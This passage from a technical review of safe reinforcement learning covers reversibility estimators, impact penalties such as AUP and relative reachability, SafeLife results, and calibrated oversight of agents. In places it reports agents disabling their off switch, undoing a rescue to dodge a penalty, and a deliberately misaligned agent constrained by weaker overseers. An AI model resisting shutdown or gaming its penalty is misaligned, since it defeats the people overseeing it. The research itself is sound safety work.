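A PPO agent without RAE walked across the grass, but with RAE it had learned to keep to the path after 500,000 steps. The estimator learned alongside the agent in this experiment, so it could recognise spoiled grass only after the agent had spoiled some.

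RAC did better during training. With the threshold β set to 0.2, a PPO agent learned to reach the goal without stepping on the grass once, averaged over ten runs, although it learned more slowly than plain PPO. Lower thresholds allowed some damage, while above 0.4 the agent never reached the goal, probably because the veto blocked every route to it.

However, the estimator had already learned about grass before this training began, from 100,000 recordings of an agent moving at random. Those recordings covered up to 12 million steps, whereas the training that spoiled no grass lasted roughly 80,000. Grinsztajn and colleagues don't report how much grass the random agent spoiled, but even one square per recording would total 100,000 squares. Ferret writes that RAC can guarantee reversible behaviour from the first step in the environment. This applies only to an agent that starts with a fully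 trained estimator.

RAC therefore moves the damage to an earlier stage, when the recordings are made. This does no harm in a simulator, where every recording starts with a fresh lawn. For a household robot, the recordings could come from a simulator, from accidents that happened anyway, or from a room full of cheap vases. They must include breakages, or the network can't learn that whole vases come before broken ones. The same recordings can serve many tasks, because the estimator doesn't use the task reward.

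### A thousand Sokoban levels

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions are irreversible. An untrained agent still gets stuck often, and then learns little from the rest of the episode.

Grinsztajn and colleagues used 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each and drew one at random for every episode. The agent gained 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 per step. They compared IMPALA with and without RAE over five seeds. IMPALA learned faster with RAE and eventually solved all the levels consistently.

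Ferret estimates that about half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a target lies against a wall. An agent with a perfect veto on irreversible actions could never finish those levels. RAE still allowed the agent to finish them, because the reward for finishing was much larger than the penalty for irreversible pushes.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The estimator had trained on 100,000 recordings of random play that plain IMPALA didn't get. The agent was also scored on the same 1,000 levels it trained on, so the result doesn't show whether it could solve new ones.

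### Balancing a pole

Cartpole is a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Once the pole has tipped too far, the agent can't recover it, so avoiding irreversible steps is nearly the same as doing the task. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the task reward, a PPO agent trained on RAE's penalty alone still reached the maximum score of 200. With a badly chosen threshold, the agent could have collected penalties at every step and learned to let the pole fall quickly to end the episode.

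Cartpole+ raises Cartpole's limit from 200 steps per attempt to 50,000. A random policy, with RAC blocking some of its moves, reached the full 50,000 at β = 0.4. The best scores of two standard learning algorithms were 1,152 for DQN and 2,801 for M-DQN. RAC's estimator was trained only on 100,000 random attempts averaging 20 steps each, or about two million steps, the same amount of experience that DQN and M-DQN had. The result is impressive, but in this task irreversibility and failure coincide.

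The best threshold also depends on how much chance there is in the environment. In another test, a random walker with RAC moved on a small grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The scores are steps survived, out of 250:

| Chance of a push | No veto | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 80.2 | 248.5 |
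| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 152.2 | 250 |

With wind, only β = 0.4 kept the walker almost completely safe, but the best values in Turf were between 0.2 and 0.3. A designer who can't try several thresholds in a simulator would have to guess.

### Useful breakage and reversible harm

Opening a parcel is irreversible, but it may be the reason for fetching it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette. If the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, it can't break the eggs, whatever the reward. They prefer a penalty, which can be large enough to protect a vase that is only slightly in the way but small enough to allow the omelette. This works only if useful breakage earns more task reward than harmful breakage. If a harmful shortcut earns enough reward, the agent will take it despite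 the penalty.

A yes-or-no test of reversibility also ignores the amount of damage. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Under RAE, a robot gets a hundred penalties if it breaks a hundred vases one by one, but only one penalty if it breaks them all in a single step by pulling down the shelf. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent can no longer reach.

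Some harm is reversible. The robot could lock someone out of the house for the night and unlock the door in the morning. Because the door can be returned to its earlier position, RAE would not penalize the action and RAC would not block it. The person's lost night is also part of the state and cannot be restored, but the robot's camera doesn't record it. If reversing an action required restoring the state exactly, though, a ticking clock in view would make every action irreversible. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter. If the robot empties a vase and refills it from the tap, the vase is fully restored unless the original water contained a measured dose of plant food.

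The lamp passes the reversibility test, as it should if the aim is to prevent damage, so the test won't stop the robot from flicking it all day. If the remote control's pictures never repeat, pressing the button is irreversible by definition, because the robot can't restore the previous picture. But nothing in two random pictures shows which came first, so the network's estimate should be close to 0.5, and the remote would probably pass too.

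Finally, RAE compares two observations without checking who caused the difference. If a person eats a sandwich in front of the robot, the robot may get the penalty because the sandwich is gone for good, which would give it a small incentive to stop people from eating.

### Undoing the step

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) list four weaknesses of RAE and RAC in *Learning to Undo*. The network's estimates can reflect the agent's habits rather than the laws of the environment. A fixed time window misses long routes back to an earlier state. The same threshold applies to very different situations. Neither method can undo a bad move, so learning to avoid irreversible steps doesn't help once the agent has taken one.

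Their replacement uses a table instead of a network. After each action, the algorithm checks whether the agent returns to the old state within K steps and updates a running average Φ(s, a). It then lowers the reward by λ(1 − Φ). Separately, a rollback rule returns the agent to its previous state if a step is much worse than expected. With their setting of 3, an agent that expected a return of −10 goes back if the new estimate is −30 or worse.

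They tested this in two small grid worlds, for 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, an agent that falls loses 100 points and goes back to the start. In Taxi, it loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place.

| Agent | Cliff: reward | Falls | Rollbacks | Taxi: reward | Illegal actions | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | – | −1,652.9 | 110.2 | – |
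| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.38 | – | −1,686.1 | 111.8 | – |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | 2.4 | −551.8 | 0.03 | 110.3 |
| Penalty and rollback | −179.8 | 0.004 | 3.4 | −567.1 | 0.07 | 111.5 |

Rollback removed more than 99% of the failures, but the agent seems to have kept making the same mistakes while the simulator undid them. In Taxi, it rolled back an average of 110.3 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the plain agent took illegal actions.

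Agents with the reversibility penalty did slightly worse than agents without it. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent resets and harmless moves that leave the agent in the same state. The choice of tasks probably contributed. An agent that falls off this cliff can walk back from the start. An agent heading for the goal rarely retraces its steps within K = 2 moves, so the penalty also applies to good moves.

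Rollback needs a way to restore the previous state, as Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge. A robot can't restore a vase it has broken, and a program can't make people forget a message they have read. A program that edits files can keep a copy, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?* that restoring the copy can erase a colleague's later work.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested rollback and several other methods on simulated robots that had to keep learning without anyone resetting the environment. In one task, a region on the way to the goal pulled the robot in with more force than its motors could overcome. As the region grew, all the methods that learn without resets got trapped more often during training. When the pull was weak enough to escape, none of them stayed trapped.

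Shaik and Venkataraman also criticise guessing the order of observations. An object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same at every moment, so the network can't tell being permanently stuck from harmlessly standing still. This matters less for RAE and RAC, which try to detect the fall itself, than for a robot that needs to notice it is stuck and call for help.

Recognising danger isn't always enough to avoid it. In a task where a cube slid towards the edge of a table, the detector separated recoverable from unrecoverable situations almost perfectly. In the hardest version, the cube still ended up out of reach in 95% of attempts, with or without the detector, because the arm couldn't get in front of it.

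### Asking a person

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, get the information from a person instead. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise states from which the agent can't recover. When the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck, the agent stops and asks for help. The person resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has just visited.

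A few labels are enough because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can therefore find where the agent got stuck by labeling the middle state of the recording, then repeatedly halving the part that contains the turning point. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten labels. In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps, while two safe reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison needed a label for every step.

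In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, PAINT requested 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps. RAE, which Xie and colleagues extended so that it could also request help, needed many more. Providing a few thousand labels is still a lot of work for a person. And if the agent first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may wrongly label the situation as reversible, which would delay the request for help for a long time. In *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, Lee (2025) tries to do without task-specific knowledge by recognising irreversible states from how the agent behaves in them, and reports fewer manual resets than with earlier methods.

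PAINT assumes that the best policy never needs an irreversible step, which rules out the omelette and many Sokoban levels. It also counts a state as irreversible when the agent can't get out of it alone. That includes both a mug on the floor, which a person can pick up in a second, and a broken vase, which no reset can repair outside a simulator. The person could say which of the two matters, but PAINT only collects labels for whether the robot is stuck. Labeling harm would take more labels because harm, unlike being stuck, can end. If the robot locks the door at step 200 and unlocks it at step 800, a label for step 1,000 won't show that the door was locked for hours.

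## SafeLife: penalising side effects

Learned reversibility can penalise a robot for a sandwich that somebody else ate, and it charges no more for pulling down a shelf of vases than for breaking one. An impact penalty is meant to fix both faults. It subtracts from the task reward a measure of how much the agent has changed the world, so nobody has to list the things the agent might break. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

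$$r = r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β scales the penalty. The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The agent is penalised for the wrong changes if the baseline is bad, and by the wrong amount if the deviation measure is bad.

### Two conveyor belts and a door

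The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A belt moves a dish one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An eaten dish is a change from the starting state, so agents with this baseline took the dish away, a behaviour called interference. Agents without any penalty usually left the dish alone, so the penalty caused the interference.

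The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause a different problem on a second belt, which carries a vase that breaks at the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as impact at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and fifteen steps remain, the agent can avoid most of the 15-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the 50 points it has already collected. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and most of their penalties with the inaction baseline produced it. The exceptions ignored changes that the agent could undo, so they did not penalise the rescue.

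*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for the latest step only. The agent then receives one penalty for lifting the vase off the belt. Afterwards the vase stays safe by default, and putting it back would add another penalty.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and from then on its fall is part of the default outcome. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the outcomes. The robot then receives the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

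Rollouts don't help when doing the task itself creates the danger. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout penalises the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the robot is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door.

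| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Vase behind the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Rescues the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo something the agent did, but rescuing the vase is the purpose of the task, while opening the door is only a means to it. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that a little short-term offsetting is desirable for this reason, but that undoing old changes can do severe harm because other people may have made plans around them.

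Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. If a robot is driving on a winding road, the car crashes whenever the robot stops acting, so the stepwise baseline treats a crash as normal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a robot would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related flaw in rollouts. Rollouts assume that the agent freezes after its next action, so they can penalise a robot for jumping because the simulated robot never prepares to land.

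### Measuring lost options

Counting how much of the scene has changed is a poor measure of deviation, since a box looks equally displaced whether the robot has moved it aside or wedged it in a corner. Relative reachability instead measures which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps the policy π needs. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

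$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\; 0\big)$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility, the largest discounted total that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the later SafeLife experiments write the agent's reward as

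$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The idea is that spilling paint or breaking equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

Both penalties are easy to compute in a world that contains only a lamp and a vase. The lamp is on or off and the vase is whole or broken, so there are four states. Initially, the lamp is off and the vase is whole. Every action takes one step, and both discount factors are 0.9. AUP uses two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 point for each step with the lamp on, and the other gives 1 point for each step with the vase whole.

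| Action | Relative reachability | AUP, lamp reward | AUP, vase reward | AUP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flick the lamp | 0.0475 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Break the vase | 0.475 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

If the robot breaks the vase, it loses two states whose reachability would have been 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. If it switches the lamp on, the two states with the lamp off are one step further away, so the penalty is (0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475. Under AUP's vase reward, the robot could collect 10 points by leaving the vase alone but only 1 by breaking it, a difference of 9. Under the lamp reward, it could collect 9 points by switching the lamp on now and 8.1 by waiting a step.

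By either measure, the penalty for the vase is ten times the penalty for a flick. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability would give 200 flicks a total penalty of 9.5, before multiplying by β. Because the penalty applies to any change that takes time to undo, it discourages this distraction, but it also discourages useful walking. Turner and colleagues found that heavy discounting led to large penalties for movement. Without discounting, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 for the lamp and 0.5 for the vase.

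Relative reachability can distinguish some kinds of damage that a yes-or-no test can't. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box right, which leaves it movable, or down, which traps it in a corner. The agent can't exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Agents penalised when the baseline was unreachable took the shorter route and trapped the box. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility pushed it right.

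The formula does less well with a hundred vases. Each vase doubles the number of states, and breaking one removes half of the states that the robot can still reach. Without discounting, the penalty is 0.5 for the first broken vase, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third, and the total for all hundred is just under 1. A robot that has already broken a few has almost no reason to avoid breaking the rest. AUP would penalise each broken vase equally if it had one auxiliary reward per vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, though their experiments weight all states equally.

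Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, but AUP also penalises it for gaining them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch keeps options it would otherwise have lost, so penalising losses alone doesn't discourage it. They tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards, and AUP with rollouts got the best outcome in all five. An AUP agent penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, and an agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline both disabled the switch and put the vase back on the belt. However, penalising gains also discourages the agent from making useful improvements.

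### The SafeLife experiments

Those grid worlds have a few dozen states each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life. In that game, a live cell on a grid survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by coming close.

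The agent's task is to build patterns in marked squares or remove red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which, like the vase, the agent can destroy without losing any task reward.

The side-effect score compares the green cells in a level after the agent leaves it with those in a copy where the agent did nothing. The score is an earth-mover distance, which measures how much green would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley average each arrangement over a further 1,000 steps because the patterns may keep changing. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. The agent doesn't see this score during training.

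Wainwright and Eckersley first trained PPO agents on the task reward alone. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on the task, but didn't fall further as the agents became more efficient. A penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state worked poorly in levels with *spawners*, which create new cells at random. Agents with this penalty tended to destroy the new cells and the spawners, another example of the sushi problem.

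Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn the value of a reward assigned at random to each one. They got a simpler auxiliary reward in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent acted at random and recorded what it saw. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learned to reduce each observation to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
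2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a PPO agent learned the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared AUP with plain PPO and with a penalty for departures from the starting state. They trained each agent on sets of eight randomly generated levels and scored it on those same levels.

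| Task | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy: build patterns | Higher | 27.8% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy: remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still: build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
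| append-spawn: build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty looks good in the first three tasks because nothing in them changes at random. The agent causes almost every departure from the starting state, so the penalty is close to the side-effect score. The penalty fails in append-spawn, where the spawners keep changing the level, which makes that task the best evidence for AUP. In prune-still-easy, AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

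How much AUP helps also depends on the levels. In separate runs on append-still-easy, AUP with the same settings earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, a much smaller improvement than in the main comparison. Side effects generally increased when training used more levels. Even with a new level in every episode, a version of AUP with a 16-number encoding could potentially cut side effects substantially without losing reward.

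It is surprising that one arbitrary auxiliary reward works at all. In the world of the lamp and the vase, half of all random assignments of reward to the four states put the highest reward in a state where the vase is broken, and breaking the vase then brings little penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that in SafeLife the values of different goals rise and fall together, so an action that lowers one usually lowers most of the others. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards also surprised them, because the smaller experiments had led them to expect that more would help. Replacing the autoencoder with a random projection of the observation removed 48% of PPO's side effects in append-spawn, but few in the other tasks.

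The agent's behaviour is sensitive to the penalty's weight, λ. When λ rose to 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the 2019 version of AUP, the agent never finishes the task if λ is above 1. That version divides the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility, and reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every attainable utility to zero. The scaled penalty is then exactly 1, so reaching a goal worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take an agent from inaction to causing harm.

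### Training for longer

If more skilled agents also caused fewer side effects, better training might make some of these penalties unnecessary. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested this in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), using append-still levels of varying difficulty. They trained PPO and DQN agents without a side-effect penalty and evaluated each over 13,000 episodes. Their side-effect score is relative to the number of green cells, so an agent that destroys all of them scores 1.

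| Agent | Levels passed | Share of possible reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random actions | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

Reward rose with training, but side effects showed no clear trend. PPO's side effects fell between 5 and 10 million steps and then stayed level. The agent with the fewest side effects passed only 4.3% of its levels, fewer than an agent acting at random did.

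In individual PPO episodes, side effects were low when the agent earned almost none or almost all of the reward, and highest in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent only partly knew what to do in the episodes with intermediate reward. An agent that can detect when it is unsure might therefore be able to act more carefully at those times.

The last row of the table is also relevant to AUP, because AUP begins with 100,000 random steps and random behaviour did by far the most damage. The agent then trains for another million steps before any penalty applies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP can still make damaging mistakes during training, because it only regularises the policy the agent eventually learns. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, make the same criticism of relative reachability, and add that what an agent learns during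 a warm-up in a simulator may not carry over to the real world.

### Adding a penalty to a change bonus

RIDE gives the agent a bonus for the distance between the embeddings of consecutive states, and it is tempting to add an impact penalty to keep that bonus under control. Suppose the penalty uses the same embedding φ and the stepwise baseline. If nothing in the room moves by itself, doing nothing leaves the robot in state s. The first time the robot reaches a new state s′ in an episode, bonus and penalty together come to

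$$w\,\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\| - \beta\,\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\| = (w-\beta)\,\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|$$

The penalty only changes the weight of the bonus. In the earlier example, opening the door moved the embedding by 0.6 and breaking the vase moved it by 0.9. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the robot gets 0.03 for the door and 0.045 for the vase, so it still gets more for breaking the vase. With β = 0.15, it loses 0.03 for the door and 0.045 for the vase, so it does best by standing still. No value of β rewards opening the door and penalises breaking the vase. If other things in the room are moving, the two terms no longer cancel exactly, because the penalty leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. However, the penalty still doesn't separate useful changes from damage.

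The penalty therefore has to measure something else, such as lost options. Turner and colleagues describe AUP's penalty as also being a distance in an embedding, but each number in that embedding is the attainable utility for one goal. A broken vase is far from a whole one because the robot can no longer do some things it could do before, even if the two look similar on camera.

The example works out much better with undiscounted relative reachability and β = 0.5. Opening the door earns a bonus of 0.06 and incurs no penalty, because the robot can close it again. Breaking the vase earns a bonus of 0.09 but incurs a penalty of 0.25, so the robot avoids it. Flicking the lamp still earns as much as opening the door, so the lamp remains a distraction.

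AUP would combine less well with an exploration bonus. Opening a door lets the robot reach many goals in the next room sooner, and AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so it would discourage some of the most useful exploration. Penalising only losses would avoid this, but it would also bring back the incentive to disable the off switch. The SafeLife experiments didn't include an exploration bonus, so they don't show how the combination would work in practice. A novelty bonus could also draw the agent to unfamiliar situations, where its estimates of attainable utility are least reliable.

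Empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on its later observations. Breaking things usually reduces it, so it might serve as both a bonus and a penalty, but Krakovna and colleagues object that maximising it would encourage an agent to interfere with the sushi. Penalising only drops in empowerment would miss cases where the agent destroys one option and creates another, because its empowerment can stay the same. Relative reachability still counts the lost option.

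### When a large impact is good

All these penalties are based on how much the agent changes its environment, and large changes can be good. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemical plant. The controller's reward is the production rate minus a penalty for the mass of waste released. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, so the controller chooses the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one doesn't change which reaction the controller chooses. If the controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

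The waste example uses a crude measure of impact. A measure of options would do better if the toxic waste closed off more options than the oxygen did. But AUP and relative reachability measure the agent's own options. In a discussion below *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Turner concedes that breaking vases on the other side of the planet would never show up in AUP's calculations. Similarly, a robot that locks someone out for the night may lose none of its own options.

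*Future tasks.* The 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent gets an extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state. In a deterministic world the reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s;s') = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big)$$

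where F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i is γ raised to the number of steps needed to complete it. D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before that. The baseline s′ is the result of doing nothing since the start. Taking the smaller value means that the agent gains nothing by preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway, so it leaves the sushi alone.

With all four states of the lamp and the vase equally likely as future tasks, the sum is 0.9025 if the robot does nothing and 0.4275 if it breaks the vase. The difference is 0.475, the same as the relative reachability penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always give the same incentives in deterministic worlds. These are the average numbers of interferences or side effects per episode in their tests:

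| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins behind boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so an agent that completes the coin task can't return to the starting state. An agent rewarded only for being able to return then has no reason to avoid other irreversible changes, and it pushes boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. The future-task agent goes around the boxes. Only the neural network version could handle a level with three coins, where it averaged 1.04 side effects.

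The future-task method answers the objection only if the probabilities F(i) are well chosen. A designer could give more weight to tasks that toxic waste would make impossible, but in the experiments, every state was an equally likely goal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback. Schimpf and Fluri say that future tasks, AUP and relative reachability all fail to distinguish good large impacts from bad ones.

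Because the future-task method uses the inaction baseline, its agent closes the front door, but it may also put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna (posting as Vika) proposes rewarding every state in which the task remains done. If the agent gets a point for each step with the vase intact, it loses future points if it then breaks the vase. More generally, the designer can penalise all impact and use the task reward to compensate for the intended part. A designer who can't write such a reward can instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the default.

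Lindner and colleagues see three problems with rewarding completed states. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue those states despite their side effects. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that earns points for as long as the task stays done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The approach also doesn't help with good side effects the designer never thought of, such as removing carbon dioxide.

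### Calibrating the penalty to a violation rate

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to supervise AI agents that are already in use. They replace the attainable utilities with scores from several *overseers*, which can be smaller models, simple rules or anything else that rates an action with a number. A main agent gives each possible action a a utility U. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

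$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The method therefore needs no auxiliary rewards and no million steps of learning their values.

It also adjusts the weight automatically. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none in the simplest case, and updates

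$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where α is the violation rate that the designer will accept and η is the step size. If α is 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and every clean action lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen clean actions cancel out one violation. This resembles the update of a Lagrange multiplier, but it comes with a guarantee. The long-run violation rate stays at or below the target for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, provided that sufficiently cautious behaviour is safe.

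Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The method also substantially reduced violations on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with opportunities for unethical behaviour, while preserving reward. In both tests, the violation rates closely matched the targets.

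Overseers can judge whether a change is good, which is information that AUP's random goals don't provide. But the formula still uses absolute differences, so an action that an overseer rates far better than the default gets the same penalty as one rated equally far worse. Someone or something also has to recognise each violation, and λ rises only after a violation. A limit of 5% may be reasonable for small coding errors, but for a robot in a room full of vases it would allow one breakage every twenty actions.

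## A robot hand that learns to touch gently

AUP and relative reachability estimate harm indirectly, from what the agent could still do afterwards. A robot hand with touch sensors can measure one kind of harm directly, as force. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a hand to avoid hard impacts. With only a penalty for force, the hand avoided touching anything. Adding a bonus for surprise about the penalty made it touch often but gently.

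### Why a force penalty stops all contact

The *impact* at each fingertip is the increase in sensed force from one step to the next, m = max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t). The penalty adds up the impacts m_i over the fingertips:

$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\sum_i \big(1 - a(m_i)\big)\, m_i, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}}$$

The function a gives the acceptability of an impact as a penalty, which is 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton (N), 1 for 2 N and 4.99 for 5 N. Ideally, a would reflect the probability of damage, but Huang and colleagues had too little data on damage, so they chose the curve by hand.

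In the main task, the hand earns a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 N, which ends the episode. The hand acts 20 times a second. It can hit the block with 5 N in one step, for a penalty of 4.99, or raise the force by about 1 N per step for five steps, for a total penalty of 0.60. The gentle press therefore earns 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which is better than the 0 for never touching the block.

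So avoiding contact is not the best policy, even with the penalty. But the hand is penalized for touching things long before it discovers the task reward. A first light touch incurs a penalty of 0.12 and earns no reward, so the hand learns to avoid the block and never discovers that pressing it earns the task reward.

### Surprise about movement and surprise about the penalty

Huang and colleagues tried two bonuses to counteract this. One, *dynamics-based surprise*, is an ordinary prediction-error bonus. Five neural networks predict the hand's next joint positions, joint velocities and touch readings, and the bonus is the negative log of the probability density they gave to what happened. Touching something is hard to predict at first, so the bonus can outweigh the penalty for a light touch. However, the hand can also earn the bonus without any penalty by moving its fingers into unfamiliar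 positions in the air.

*Penalty-based surprise* uses five networks that predict only the impact penalty. If S is −log of the density they gave to the actual penalty, the bonus is

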